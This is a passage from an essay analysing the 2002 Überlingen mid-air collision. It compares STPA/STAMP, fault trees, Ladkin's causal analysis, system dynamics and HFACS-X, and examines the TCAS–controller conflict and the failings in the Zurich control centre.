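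But obeying different sources was not enough to cause a collision, since the crews in the second row also do this and pass safely. Each source had, in effect, a plan for both aircraft. The controller's plan was for the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing to stay level, while the TCAS units had coordinated a climb for the Tupolev and a descent for the Boeing. Either plan would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. If each crew followed a different plan, the aircraft could still stay apart, or they could both descend.

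Whether TCAS agreed or conflicted with the controller was close to chance. It depended on the Tupolev being about 50 feet higher than the Boeing, a difference too small for a controller to rely on when the display gives levels in hundreds of feet. If the Tupolev had been 50 feet lower than the Boeing, its TCAS would probably have issued a descend advisory, matching the controller's instruction.

The TCAS plan could also tolerate a crew that did nothing. If the Tupolev had stayed at level 360 while the Boeing descended, about 775 feet would have separated them. But the plan could not tolerate a manoeuvre opposite to the one it advised. Leveson's specification includes the assumption that the other aircraft will not make an abrupt manoeuvre that defeats the escape. She notes that this assumption places a constraint on pilots and the air traffic control system, and that somebody must enforce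 it. At Überlingen, an air traffic control instruction led to the opposing manoeuvre.

The Boeing crew's prompt compliance may also have prevented TCAS from issuing a reversal. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev's descent would have opened the 100-foot gap that a reversal required.

Neither of Leveson's texts contains a table of this kind. In her 2004 procedure, the analyst examines the implications of having several sources of control, and Leveson notes that an accident could follow if the controller's instruction conflicts with the RA. The procedure doesn't include a method for listing the combinations, a gap that later extensions of STPA address.

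She shows that a remedy can add unsafe control actions to the list. If designers require pilots always to follow the RA, the analyst must add the case of a pilot who does not. If they have the aircraft fly the RA automatically, the software can stop the manoeuvre too soon, as a pilot could before.

### Compare the result with MITRE's fault tree

Leveson tested STPA by comparing it with a fault tree for TCAS II. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and repeatedly breaks it down into the events that could produce it, until the analyst reaches causes that need no further explanation. MITRE, an American research organisation, built the tree Leveson used. MITRE's safety studies of TCAS II go back at least to the FAA's *System safety study of minimum TCAS II* (1984).

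Leveson called the fault tree the best she had seen for a complex system that depends on software. It has nearly 300 boxes for a single hazard, near mid-air collision, and includes errors by pilots and controllers. Yet it omits the factors behind the Überlingen collision. No branch describes a pilot who receives conflicting instructions from TCAS and the controller, and follows the controller.

She cautions that it would be unfair to make too much of the difference, because she and her colleagues already knew about the accident when they compared the two methods. She still defends STPA, pointing out that it requires an analyst to check coordination between decision-makers as a possible cause, whereas such problems are awkward to express in a tree built from chains of events.

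The comparison turned up other gaps. MITRE's analysts ended some branches with a note that the fault depended on human factors. In one, a pilot takes the wrong action because of information on the traffic display. An analyst using STPA would then ask what was missing or misleading on the display, and why. Another branch ends with TCAS failing to issue an "Advisory Not OK" message, which designers had replaced with reversals several years before the system was certified.

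This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because Leveson was judging her own method. She also compares the two analyses through examples and gives no count of the scenarios in each, so readers cannot tell whether the tree contains anything that STPA missed. The outdated branch shows that nobody had kept the tree up to date, which can happen with any analysis.

An analyst can also draw the Überlingen scenario as a fault tree. It needs four conditions joined by "and": the controller tells one aircraft to descend, TCAS tells the other to descend, the first crew follows the controller, and the second follows TCAS. Leveson accepts that much of an STPA could be presented as a tree, and MITRE's analysts, like her, began from the incorrect control actions of each component. The remaining difference is how the analyst searches. Leveson argues that a fault tree depends on the analyst's imagination,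 while STPA supplies a list of questions, including one about overlaps.

The comparison supports that narrower claim. An analyst who has to ask what happens when two decision-makers direct the same aircraft will probably find this conflict, while one without that prompt may not. The comparison does not show that someone using STPA before 2002 would have picked out this scenario as urgent, because the method produces many scenarios and does not rank them by likelihood.

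Later comparisons avoid the problem of analysing a known accident. In her 2011 book, Leveson reports that engineers from the Japanese space agency and MIT, her own university, applied STPA to an uncrewed cargo spacecraft that already had a fault tree analysis made to NASA's standards. They found every cause in the fault tree and some others, mostly involving software and human error. An STPA analysis of the US missile defence system found ways an accidental launch could happen that earlier studies had missed. These results are better evidence for the method, though Leveson says there have been few formal comparisons.

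According to Leveson, the designers of TCAS II knew that a controller without information about RAs might cause problems, and accepted this for technical reasons. They would therefore have learned nothing new from an analysis that identified the missing feedback path. She thinks STPA could have helped them investigate, through simulation and analysis, how safe their decision was.

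## Explain why each party's action made sense to it

After listing the unsafe control actions, an analyst reconstructs each decision-maker's process model and asks whether the action was reasonable given that model. Ladkin's 2004 analysis uses a test of causation and decision theory rather than STAMP, but it sets out who knew what in the last half-minute, which is the detail needed for this step.

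Ladkin uses the term "rational cognitive state" for all the information a person has received, plus whatever can be correctly inferred from it. A process model also reflects what the person forgot, misheard or never noticed. If twelve warnings sound in a cockpit at once, the rational cognitive state includes all twelve, but a real pilot would know only that several alarms were sounding. The rational cognitive state is therefore an upper limit on what each person could have known. The BFU's recordings and interviews help establish how much of that information each person took in.

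### Compare what each party knew

Ladkin's comparison, written out in words, looks like this:

| | Boeing's position | Tupolev's position | The RAs | A third aircraft at the Tupolev's two o'clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Knows position and altitude | Knows position and altitude | Does not know of them | Has no reason to believe in one |
| Boeing crew | Knows position and altitude | Knows horizontal position only | Knows of its own and its direction | Has no reason to believe in one |
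| Tupolev crew | Knows horizontal position only | Knows position and altitude | Knows of its own and its direction | Has reason to believe in one |

The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights at ten o'clock when the controller told them of traffic at two o'clock, so they had grounds to think there was a third aircraft, although none existed. Ladkin calls the three states mutually contradictory and says he knows of no simpler example in which one common slip produces this result.

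Some of these differences are only gaps in knowledge, but the parties' expectations of what would happen next conflicted more clearly. The controller, and apparently the Tupolev's instructor, expected the Tupolev to pass beneath a Boeing that stayed at flight level 360. The Boeing's crew relied on the Tupolev not descending.

Two of Ladkin's entries need correcting. He says the table describes the first few seconds of the encounter, but the controller gave the wrong bearing 17 seconds after the RAs. Until then, the Tupolev's crew had no reason to think there was a third aircraft.

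Ladkin also assumes that neither crew knew the other aircraft's altitude. According to the BFU, however, the TCAS display shows the difference in altitude in hundreds of feet, and the pilot flying the Tupolev read a difference of zero from it four seconds before the traffic advisory. By Ladkin's definition, this information belongs in the rational cognitive state. A crew that knew it was descending and still read a difference near zero could have inferred that the other aircraft was descending too. The crews may not have looked, though. Both aircraft had small displays added after manufacture, and the BFU thought pilots were more likely to overlook such information on them.

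The table also treats the Tupolev's crew as if they all understood the situation in the same way. When the instructor, who was searching ahead and to the right, asked where the traffic was, the copilot answered that it was on the left. During the controller's last message, the navigator said that the other aircraft would pass beneath them.

Masys (2005), in *A systemic perspective of situation awareness*, argues that awareness is spread across people, groups and machines, and analyses Überlingen on that basis. This describes the Tupolev's cockpit better than a single row in a table can, but it adds no new facts about what anyone knew. Masys also cites a study of major airlines that attributed 88 per cent of accidents involving human error to problems with situation awareness. That figure is weak support for any particular explanation, because an investigator who already knows the outcome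 can describe most errors as a loss of awareness.

### Explain the controller's and the Boeing crew's actions

The controller had few cues to help him notice the conflict early. The Boeing reached level 360 at 21:29:50, but its crew did not report this because no rule required it. Twenty-one seconds later, with the aircraft still about 64 miles apart, the Tupolev's crew called in at the same level. The paper strips did not reveal the conflict either, because both aircraft were flying direct routes that no longer matched their strips, and the strips had no reporting point in common.

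The Tupolev's strip showed level 350 for the part of its route after Trasadingen, the radio beacon it was flying towards. The controller may have chosen to send the Tupolev down because it had to descend soon anyway.

After repeating the instruction, the controller saw from the Tupolev's radar label that it had begun to descend, and considered the conflict solved. He then turned to the Airbus, whose crew was calling on the other frequency. He told the BFU that he would have kept watching if the Airbus had not called. Turning away was reasonable given his belief that the Boeing was in level flight. His process model had been correct when he formed it, but he received no feedback to update it.

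The controller's wrong bearing was probably a slip. The BFU suggests that he may have described a mirror image of the situation. Ladkin points out that the Tupolev was at the Boeing's two o'clock, so the bearing would have been right for the Boeing's crew. Ladkin considers such slips common and normally harmless.

The Boeing's crew received no conflicting instructions, because the controller had not told them to change level. Their only warning that the two aircraft's instructions conflicted was his call to the Tupolev. The RA sounded during the last second of that call, and the BFU thinks the commander turned his attention to the RA at once and probably did not work out what the call implied. The copilot had no headset on and could not hear the call. Both pilots had practised RAs in a simulator, but the exercises had not included an RA that contradicted a controller's instruction.

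### Explain the Tupolev crew's choice

The Tupolev's crew had been following the Boeing on their display since 21:33:18, when it was about 27 miles away. By the time the controller spoke, they had been discussing it for a minute and a half and probably expected to have to avoid it. The instruction to descend therefore confirmed that the controller had seen the same problem and chosen a solution. The BFU believes that the crew would have followed the RA if this instruction had not come first, which is plausible but cannot be confirmed from the recordings.

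The BFU offers three possible reasons for the instructor's decision, and could not determine which of them applied:

- He had great confidence in air traffic control and was not inclined to question it.
- He doubted that an RA entitled him to depart from a controller's instruction.
- He did not know TCAS well enough to realise that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite RA.

The crew's training and experience make the last of these credible. They had completed a 48-hour course, but without simulator practice, because their airline had no simulator with TCAS. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights. In the first half of 2002, the pilot flying had made 12 international flights with TCAS and the instructor had made four. According to the airline, neither had ever received an RA in service.

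The crew's hierarchy also made the decision harder to reverse. The instructor had ordered the descent without consulting anyone, and the copilot who questioned it had no official role on the flight. The BFU found that he did not press the point strongly enough to make the instructor reconsider.

There is one sign that the pilot flying may have hesitated. Six seconds after the RA he pulled the control column back, and the rate of descent stopped increasing. The BFU accepts that this could have been a late response to the RA or to the copilot's words, but thinks he was only steadying a descent he had begun abruptly. The controller then repeated the instruction, and the pilot pushed the column forward again.

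Learmount reported soon after the accident that individual pilots from British, Danish and Russian airlines, the Royal Air Force and two European pilots' unions said they would probably have made the same choice. Some knew their own procedures required the opposite. The sample was informal, and Learmount's provisional timeline wrongly put the RA before the controller's first instruction.

### Read the rules then in force

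A crew's process model includes its understanding of which instruction to obey. In 2002 that understanding depended on which document a pilot had read. The table covers the main documents that the BFU and Ladkin compared. PANS-OPS is ICAO's set of procedures for flight operations, and the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) were an association of European regulators.

| Source | Rule or advice for the pilot | Status for the Tupolev |
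|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 2 | The commander remains responsible for whatever action best averts a collision, including manoeuvres based on RAs | International rules of the air |
| ICAO Annex 10 | Manoeuvres opposite to an RA must be avoided | International guidance, in a mainly technical document |
| ICAO PANS-OPS | ACAS assists pilots, who keep their best judgement and full authority | International procedures |
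| EUROCONTROL publications | Always follow an RA | Recommendation |
| JAA Leaflet 11 | If a controller's instruction and an RA conflict, the pilot should follow the RA | No legal force, as Russia was not a JAA member |
| German aeronautical publication | Follow every RA, unless the traffic is in sight and no change of path is needed; never manoeuvre opposite to an RA | Applied in German airspace |
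| German air traffic order | Pilots remain responsible for avoiding a collision, including when on-board equipment recommends a manoeuvre | German law |
| Tu-154M manual, on the purpose of TCAS | Lookout and controllers' instructions matter most; TCAS is an additional aid | The airline's own manual |
| Tu-154M manual, on using TCAS | Manoeuvring opposite to an RA is prohibited | The airline's own manual |

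The rules conflicted, but they supported a climb more than a descent. A climb would have gone against only the manual's ranking of controllers' instructions above TCAS. PANS-OPS also provided for pilots who left a clearance because of an RA, requiring them to notify the controller and return to the clearance afterwards. The descent went against Annex 10, the German publication, the manual's own prohibition and the European advice.

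The crew would have known their own manual best, and it gave support both for following TCAS and for following the controller. One passage described TCAS as a help to crews who had no link with air traffic control, and the table of responses to RAs was headed as a recommendation. The equipment maker's guide, which the crew's instructors had used in training, called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The BFU notes that a reader could take this to mean that TCAS mattered only when the controller was absent. According to Learmount, the Russian authorities confirmed that controllers' commands took precedence.

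A Russian right-of-way rule may also have encouraged the descent. When two aircraft met at the same level, pilots were to descend if the other aircraft was on their left and climb if it was on their right. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left. The rule did not apply in German airspace, but Ladkin suggests that the crew may have followed it out of habit. The cockpit conversation that the BFU describes contains no evidence of this.

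### Test the argument for a rational descent

Ladkin argues that an ideally rational commander in the Tupolev, given the wrong bearing, could have decided to descend. His reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. The controller has reported traffic at two o'clock, which the crew cannot see and TCAS does not display.
2. The controller wants the Tupolev to descend, so this traffic must be at its level or above, and climbing could make that conflict worse.
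3. The aircraft that TCAS displays is in sight, so the crew can avoid it more easily than one they cannot see.
4. The rules put avoiding a collision above following an RA, and allow a crew that has the traffic in sight not to follow one.
5. It may therefore be better to descend towards the visible aircraft than to climb towards the invisible one.

Ladkin stresses that his argument is theoretical and that he does not claim the crew reasoned this way. He wants to show that a common slip by a controller can lead, through sound reasoning, to a manoeuvre against an RA. But most of the argument's premises are weaker than he suggests.

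Concern about unseen traffic cannot explain the crew's original decision to descend. The controller's first instruction mentioned only crossing traffic, and the crew had every reason to think he meant the aircraft they were already watching. The wrong bearing he gave later could at most help explain why they kept descending.

Even then, an ideal reasoner should have doubted that a third aircraft existed. Ladkin himself writes that all aircraft at these levels carry the transponders that TCAS detects, and that controllers often make mistakes of this kind. A wrong bearing was therefore likelier than an aircraft missing from the display. The copilot seems to have taken the bearing to be wrong, since he placed the traffic on the left.

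If there had been a third aircraft, the inference about height would be sound. The controller had reported traffic at flight level 360, and the Tupolev was already below that, so a climb would have taken it back towards that traffic.

Seeing the Boeing was much less useful than assumed in the third step. Ladkin concedes that the crew saw only lights, with no cues to depth or altitude. The BFU calculated that when the RAs sounded, the Boeing would have appeared 2.3 milliradians across from the Tupolev, like an object 2.3 metres wide seen from a kilometre away. It reached 10.4 milliradians only eight seconds before the collision. The BFU concluded that neither crew could judge the other aircraft's height or path by eye in time to avoid it.

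The argument also omits an inference that an ideal reasoner should make. TCAS units coordinate their RAs, so a "climb" RA against another equipped aircraft means the other crew has probably been told to descend. A commander who knew this would expect the visible aircraft to be heading for the same airspace as the Tupolev. The German publication gave this coordination as a reason never to manoeuvre against an RA.

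The premise about the rules fails as well. Ladkin writes that descending was the only decision consistent with all the crew's required procedures, once their exceptions are included. In the lecture slides *The Safety and Failure of Avionics Systems* (2004), Ladkin concedes one exception, JAA Leaflet 11. The prohibitions in the German publication and the Tu-154M manual are a more serious problem for this claim. Having the traffic in sight could excuse a crew from climbing, but it did not permit them to descend. Ladkin could reply that the commander's duty to avoid a collision overrides these prohibitions. But that duty would justify whatever manoeuvre the commander judged safest, so the case for descending would again depend on the doubtful third aircraft.

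A more general problem remains despite these objections. A controller may know of an aircraft that a crew can neither see nor find on their display, and an RA against a different aircraft may send them towards it. The crew then faces two real threats without complete information about either. Ladkin uses this case to argue against making RAs mandatory. The BFU's account better explains the crew's decision at Überlingen. In that account, the crew trusted an instruction that matched what they expected and had already begun to carry it out.

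### Examine the claim that TCAS worked as designed

After the accident, many commentators said TCAS had performed perfectly. Ladkin's proof that the use of ACAS was nonetheless a necessary cause applies the counterfactual test, under which one event is a necessary cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. Without the RA, the Boeing would have stayed at its cleared level and the Tupolev would have passed beneath it, so the Boeing's descent was a necessary cause of the collision. The equipment issued an RA and the pilot followed it, so the descent consisted entirely of ACAS behaviour, and the use of ACAS was therefore also a necessary cause.

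The proof is convincing, but its conclusion is limited. By the same test, the controller's instruction was also a necessary cause if, as the BFU believes, the crew would otherwise have followed the RA. The test does not rank causes or assign blame, and it cannot show whether TCAS makes flying safer overall. In his slides, Ladkin concludes, more usefully, that the interaction between TCAS and the controller is critical to safety.

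The opposing view is that the equipment met its specification. The BFU found no evidence of a malfunction in either aircraft. The absence of a reversal was consistent with the logic, which required a 100-foot gap that the aircraft never opened. The BFU defends such conditions for reversals because frequent reversals would undermine pilots' trust in RAs.

Both views can be true, because they refer to different systems. Ladkin uses "TCAS" for the equipment and "ACAS" for everything needed to avoid a collision. The equipment cannot move an aircraft, so ACAS must include the crews. If the commander and the pilot flying are different people, each is a separate component, because they have to agree on a manoeuvre and carry it out. An encounter between two aircraft therefore has four to six main components. Überlingen had five: two TCAS units, the Boeing's commander, and the Tupolev's instructor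 and pilot flying. TCAS worked as designed, but ACAS did not, because the Tupolev's crew acted against the design.

The BFU's position is closer to this view than the phrase "worked as designed" suggests. The BFU describes TCAS as semi-automatic and explicitly divides the work between computer and crew. It also concludes that ACAS, as authorities had introduced it, did not fully serve its purpose because the rules were unclear.

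The controller's place in the system is more disputed. The BFU treats air traffic control and TCAS as separate functions, and holds that an RA takes priority over anything the controller says. Ladkin suggests that the controller may belong inside the system boundary, because his words could change what a crew did. The evidence favours Ladkin here. The design separated the two functions, but the controller could still speak to the crew after the RAs, without knowing that his role had changed.

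However, Ladkin goes too far when he suggests in the slides that the smallest change needed to prevent the accident was for the controller to say "ten o'clock". By then the Tupolev had been descending for about 16 seconds, and some of its crew could already see the Boeing at that bearing. A correct call would have kept the instructor from searching in the wrong direction, but it would not have alerted him that the Boeing was also descending.

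## Trace the weakened safeguards to the control centre

The controller's first instruction conflicted with the resolution advisory (RA) because the two came within seconds of each other. TCAS II issues no RA at these heights if the aircraft are more than about 700 feet apart vertically and moving further apart. At a normal 1,000 feet per minute, the Tupolev would have taken 42 seconds to descend 700 feet. If it had started down by about 21:34:14, TCAS would probably have issued no RA, leaving the crew with only one instruction to follow, but the controller did not give his first instruction until 35 seconds after that.

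To explain the delay, an analyst moves up the control structure to the organisation that set the controller's working conditions. Wong (2004) did this in *A STAMP model of the Überlingen aircraft collision accident*, an MIT master's thesis advised by Leveson that concentrates on the controller and the Zurich control centre. Wong first examines each component's role and safety problems, then how the components interacted and communication failed. Wong then uses a simulation model of the control room to show how the problems developed over time.

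### Follow the control structure upwards

The aircraft collided over Germany, in airspace that Germany had delegated to the Swiss air navigation service, Skyguide. According to the BFU, Skyguide had been a public limited company since January 2001. It had grown out of the state service, and the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation supervised it.

Skyguide's management set the staffing, equipment and written instructions for the Zurich centre. A chief controller briefed each shift, and the controllers directed the aircraft. Managers were supposed to learn about problems through incident reports and safety audits.

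Skyguide had a suitable written safety constraint. Its safety policy of October 2001, which Johnson reproduces from the BFU report, called for regular safety assessments of changes to existing systems, including engineering systems. The BFU found that the policy met international requirements and anticipated some that were not yet compulsory. The analyst therefore has to find out why the policy had so little effect in the control room.

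### State what each safeguard should have done

Two controllers and two assistants normally worked the night shift. When traffic fell, one controller would rest in a lounge, too far away to hear a call for help. The controller who stayed that night had one assistant.

He also had to do two jobs that Zurich normally gave to separate controllers. The BFU explains that a planning controller studies the strips and warns an executive controller if aircraft will be too close where their routes cross. That night he had no second controller to warn him, and he had to change workstations whenever he spoke to the Airbus.

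The table compares the times of the safeguards with 21:33:49, the latest time at which an instruction would have preserved separation. The time for the visual short-term conflict alert (STCA) is calculated from its 120-second setting.

| Safeguard | Constraint it should have enforced | State that night | When it could have warned the controller | Time left before 21:33:49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second controller | Somebody looks ahead for conflicts while a colleague talks to aircraft | Resting in the lounge | From 21:30:11, when both aircraft were on the frequency at level 360 | Up to 3 min 38 s |
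| Automatic matching of radar returns to flight plans | The controller can see which flight each return belongs to | Off; the controller had to match them by hand | It gives no warning itself | |
| Visual STCA | The controller learns of a conflict while an orderly solution is still possible | Off | About 21:33:00 | 49 s |
| Telephone lines | A neighbouring centre that sees a danger can report it | Main lines off, backup line faulty | Just after 21:33:24 | Less than 25 s |
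| Audible STCA | The controller notices a conflict that earlier warnings did not reveal | Working, but nobody heard it | 21:35:00 | None: 71 s too late |

The second controller and the visual STCA offered the best chances of an orderly solution. Karlsruhe, the neighbouring German centre, could also have helped, but with less time. Its own STCA showed the conflict at 21:33:24. The controller there tried the direct line to Zurich and got a busy signal, then a ringing tone during 11 further attempts. The rules for warning the crews directly did not apply in these circumstances. If a call had got through at once, it would probably have been too late to preserve full separation, but Zurich would have had about 50 seconds to get the Tupolev descending early enough to avoid an RA.

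The telephone failure that kept Karlsruhe's warning from reaching the Zurich controller also took up his attention while the conflict developed. From about 21:31 he was trying, without success, to phone Friedrichshafen airport about the Airbus.

The loss of automatic matching is harder to connect with the collision. The Tupolev's strip, which the BFU reproduces, showed level 350 after the Trasadingen beacon, but the aircraft was not expected there until 21:42, more than six minutes after the collision. Its level was therefore still consistent with the strip, and automatic matching would not have revealed the discrepancy that Johnson suggests the controller was left to detect by hand. Working without automatic matching added to the controller's load, but the loss of the visual STCA probably mattered more.

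Flight International reported that the STCA was down for maintenance, but only its visual warning was. The main radar computer was still running and generated the audible alert, although technicians had disconnected it from the workstations' displays. Johnson thinks the controller missed the sound because he was busy giving instructions, which is a reasonable explanation for him but not for the other people in the room. In any case, the alert sounded 11 seconds after the controller's first instruction and contained no information about the Boeing's descent. The BFU thought it would only have stressed the urgency of a conflict he already knew about.

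### Trace the losses to one maintenance job

Most of the equipment losses in the table came from one job rather than from independent failures. Zurich's division of its upper airspace caused problems for flights using the new 1,000-foot vertical separation minimum, so Skyguide planned six hours of work on the flight-plan processing system to change the sectors. Work began at 21:10, and by about 21:13 the technicians had taken the normal radar display and the direct telephone lines out of service.

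Johnson traces how little of this reached the people who needed to know:

- Two official instructions described the work, but not its effects on the night shift.
- The documentation did not mention the loss of telephone lines to other centres.
- A separate memorandum warned that controllers would lose the visual STCA, but did not spell out that they would have to match radar returns to flight plans by hand.
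- The chief controller told both controllers about the work, but not about the written instructions. The controllers had time in their schedule to read the briefing documents and did not do so.
- Nobody told the neighbouring centres.

Skyguide had also arranged for a system manager to be on duty at a separate workstation and for another manager to coordinate the controllers and technicians. The chief controller did not mention either of them. The controller on duty thought he had to do the system manager's tasks himself, as controllers normally did late in the evening, in addition to planning, radio work and supervision.

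In STAMP terms, the controller's process model of his own control room was wrong. He did not know which defences he had lost or who could help him. The resting controller's model was probably incomplete too, and Johnson suggests he might have stayed if he had known about the telephones.

Johnson's main explanation is that nobody had properly assessed the risks of the work. Skyguide was setting up a "Centre of Competence" for safety, quality, audit and risk management, but staff shortages had delayed it. According to the BFU passage that Johnson quotes, the safety policy implied that this centre should take part in planning the sector change. It did not take part, and the risk manager could not assess the work because nobody had told them about it. Johnson marks the missing assessment as an assumption in his diagrams, but the BFU passage supports it well.

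He therefore argues that having one controller on duty was not the root cause by itself. The danger came from combining it with major technical work whose risks nobody had recognised. He adds 17 recommendations to the BFU's 19, and several of them address this combination:

- Planners should assess the combined effect of losing several systems, as well as the loss of each one separately.
- Staffing should match the greatest workload that controllers could plausibly face, and managers should tell them when extra people are available.
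- Risk assessments should compare different ways of doing the work. An assessment of one chosen plan can easily become a justification for it.

The last recommendation raises the question of whether Skyguide could have done the work in stages, keeping either the telephones or the visual STCA in service throughout. The BFU did not answer this question.

Johnson accepts that his argument is counterfactual and that no experiment can show what an assessment would have found. Managers at the time had guidance to consider combinations of people, equipment and procedures, but it included no worked example on this scale. Still, some necessary precautions did not require a sophisticated method. A list of the systems due to go out of service would have shown that Zurich would lose its early conflict warning and its links to other centres on the same night. Asking the second controller to stay until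 the work was finished would have been an obvious response.

### Model how the practice lasted

Poor planning explains the state of the equipment, but the custom of leaving one controller alone was much older. Zurich had once put three controllers on the night shift so one could take a break. When staff shortages reduced the shift to two, the break schedule stayed the same. Skyguide had no written rules for the night shift. Its procedures for a controller working alone applied only by day and required a supervisor and a colleague the controller could call on for help.

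Two near misses had occurred at Zurich, even by day, while controllers were working under these procedures. Swiss accident investigators and the Federal Office of Civil Aviation raised concerns, and Zurich replied that other countries worked the same way. Johnson notes that EUROCONTROL's guidelines would normally call for a formal risk assessment after such incidents, but Zurich did not carry out a thorough one.

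A control structure shows who could have changed this practice, but not why it persisted for years. Wong used system dynamics to study how problems in the control room developed. This method, which Jay Forrester and colleagues developed at MIT in the 1950s, represents a system as stocks, flows and feedback loops. UNIGIS Salzburg's *Lesson 2 System dynamics* defines a stock as a part of the system that holds a measurable amount of something, like water in a lake. Flows are the rates at which the contents enter or leave. A feedback loop exists when the amount in a stock affects the stock's flows, directly or through other parts of the system.

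An invented control centre, much simpler than Wong's subject, shows how this works. The stock is the number of qualified controllers. The centre has 100 and needs 112, a gap similar to the European shortage of about 12 per cent that Johnson's review mentions. Each year's staffing follows from the flows:

controllers next year = controllers now + newly trained − departures

If the centre trains eight people a year and loses eight, the gap stays at 12. But suppose the shortage leads to overtime, which makes two more people leave. After a year, the centre has 98 controllers and a gap of 14. Experienced staff then have less time to teach, so the centre trains only seven people the next year, and it loses 11. That leaves 94 controllers and a gap of 18. This is a *reinforcing loop*, in which a change leads to more change in the same direction.

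A *balancing loop* works against the change. At Zurich, near misses should have led to reports, reports to a risk assessment, and the assessment to better staffing at night, but this loop was too weak to correct the practice. The BFU found that some controllers were reluctant to report safety problems because they feared punishment. When official bodies did raise the near misses, management defended the practice. Meanwhile, each night without an accident could make the practice look safer than it was.

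*A Hybrid Approach to the Creation* describes how analysts can base such models on a STAMP control structure, so that the loops correspond to the arrangements meant to keep the system safe. Unlike a timeline, these models can represent a slow decline in which no single event stands out. But somebody has to decide how strongly overtime affects departures, or how much a quiet year adds to managers' confidence, and one accident provides little evidence for such numbers. These models are better suited to testing whether an explanation is consistent than to predicting when an accident will happen.

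Wong's recommendations agree with the BFU's and add several new ones. The agreement somewhat supports the BFU's findings, but it is a weak test of STAMP because STAMP's inventor supervised the thesis and the BFU had already investigated the same events.

### Classify the flaws with HFACS-X

Another approach adds STAMP's categories to a method designed to analyse human error. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), first developed for US naval aviation, sorts the causes of an accident into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that preceded them, supervision, and organisational influences. In *An Extension of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Harris and Li (2010) criticised HFACS for not specifying how a cause at one level produced a cause at the next, and for assuming that outside influences always entered an organisation at the top.

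That assumption may suit an air force that runs its own airfields and air traffic control, but an airline depends on many other organisations. In the extended version, HFACS-X, the analyst examines each organisation separately and then links the causes using Leveson's three groups of control flaws. An error spreads from one organisation through somebody's unsafe act and can affect another at any level.

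Harris and Li use Überlingen as their example. Their main findings about Zurich fit the three groups as follows:

| Control flaw | What it includes | Examples at Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate control action | Hazards nobody identified; missing or ineffective measures; wrong process models; poor coordination between decision-makers | Management accepted one controller on duty; nobody coordinated the sector work with its effects on equipment |
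| Inadequate execution of a control action | Failures of communication; poor performance by people or equipment; delay | Zurich lost radar and STCA functions; stand-by staff were available but nobody called them |
| Inadequate or missing feedback | Feedback that designers left out, that came late or that did not get through; faulty sensors | Karlsruhe could not reach Zurich; the Boeing's crew could not report its RA in time |

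The links run down through the organisation. Skyguide's tolerance of the night-time custom was a problem of organisational climate that led to inadequate supervision. This left the controller overloaded and less aware of the traffic, so he acted late. His mistakes then directly affected the Tupolev crew's awareness and teamwork. This supports Harris and Li's point that outside influences need not enter an organisation through its management.

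They combined the two methods partly because they think STAMP covers too little about people. They say it treats human error essentially as a faulty mental model, and management and social problems merely as sources of failed control. They call its implicit model of behaviour "somewhat deterministic" and add that Leveson herself had called its treatment of human error underspecified.

The criticism has some force. An analyst can write that the controller wrongly believed the Boeing was level, but overload, tiredness and inattention could each produce that belief, and each needs a different remedy. The Tupolev's copilot is a better example. He pointed out the "climb" call but did not press the matter. A faulty process model does not describe his difficulty, whereas HFACS has a category for crew teamwork problems.

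However, a category is not an explanation either, and several of Harris and Li's classifications do not fit the evidence:

- They say the controller's error left the Tupolev's crew initially unaware of the Boeing. The crew had in fact been watching it on their display for a minute and a half before he spoke.
- They connect the missing visual STCA and the telephone failure with the controller's failure to see that the conflict continued after his first instruction. Both safeguards would have been most useful before that instruction.
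- They classify the staffing custom partly as a violation of rules by supervisors. The BFU found no written rules for the night shift, so it is unclear which rule they mean.

A more serious gap is that Harris and Li do not apply Leveson's category of poor coordination between decision-makers to the conflict between the controller and TCAS in their discussion. HFACS-X divides an accident by organisation, and TCAS is a machine that belongs to none of the organisations they analyse. They attribute the crew's choice mainly to training, experience and poor teamwork. An analyst who relied on this method alone could recommend better training without asking why the system allowed two incompatible instructions.

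Harris and Li acknowledge that nobody had yet tested whether different analysts would assign the same control flaws to the same events. They also say the method still has to be shown to work on accidents involving more organisations.

### Compare the methods on the same facts

The choice of method can strongly affect a recommendation, as analyses of the extra staff at Zurich show. Harris and Li note that a stand-by controller and a system manager were on call and that nobody used them. They conclude that suitable measures existed but people carried them out poorly. Johnson, who worked back through the planning of the shift, found that the controller did not know about the additional support. Harris and Li's account suggests teaching controllers to ask for help sooner, while Johnson's suggests changing the briefing. Changing the briefing is the better remedy, since a controller cannot call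 on staff he does not know are available.

An analyst using STAMP would reach Johnson's answer by asking what the controller believed and what feedback he had. Johnson reached it with an events and causal factors chart, which shows events in boxes and the conditions that made them more likely in ovals. He marks his sources and assumptions on the chart, which makes his reasoning unusually easy to check. However, the chart does not prompt an analyst to look for two decision-makers acting on the same process.

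HFACS has the advantage of using the same fixed categories for every accident, so researchers can combine many cases and look for statistical links between, say, poor supervision and pilots' errors. A detailed STAMP model of one control room is much harder to combine with other cases.

The facts available to an analyst can matter as much as the method. RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* lists two analyses of the accident whose results differ somewhat, although both used Why-Because Analysis, which builds a graph of causes with the counterfactual test. Christina Junge presented hers in February 2004, using information from professional contacts. Jörn Stuphorn and Jan Sanders based theirs on the BFU's final report, which came out three months later.

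Johnson considers the lessons about safety management arguably more important for long-term safety than those about TCAS, the controller and the crews. He has a good case for Zurich in 2002, since a second controller or a working visual alert could have prevented the conflict between instructions. But a controller in a well-staffed and fully equipped centre can still notice a traffic conflict late and give an instruction just as an RA sounds. Better planning makes that situation rarer, but a crew who meet it must still choose between the controller's instruction and the RA.

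## Decide which instruction takes precedence

The main remedy after Überlingen was a rule that pilots follow the resolution advisory (RA), whatever the controller has told them. This rule fully protects two aircraft only if both crews obey it, and European radar data suggest that many crews fly their RAs late, weakly or not at all.

### Trace the rule from Japan to ICAO

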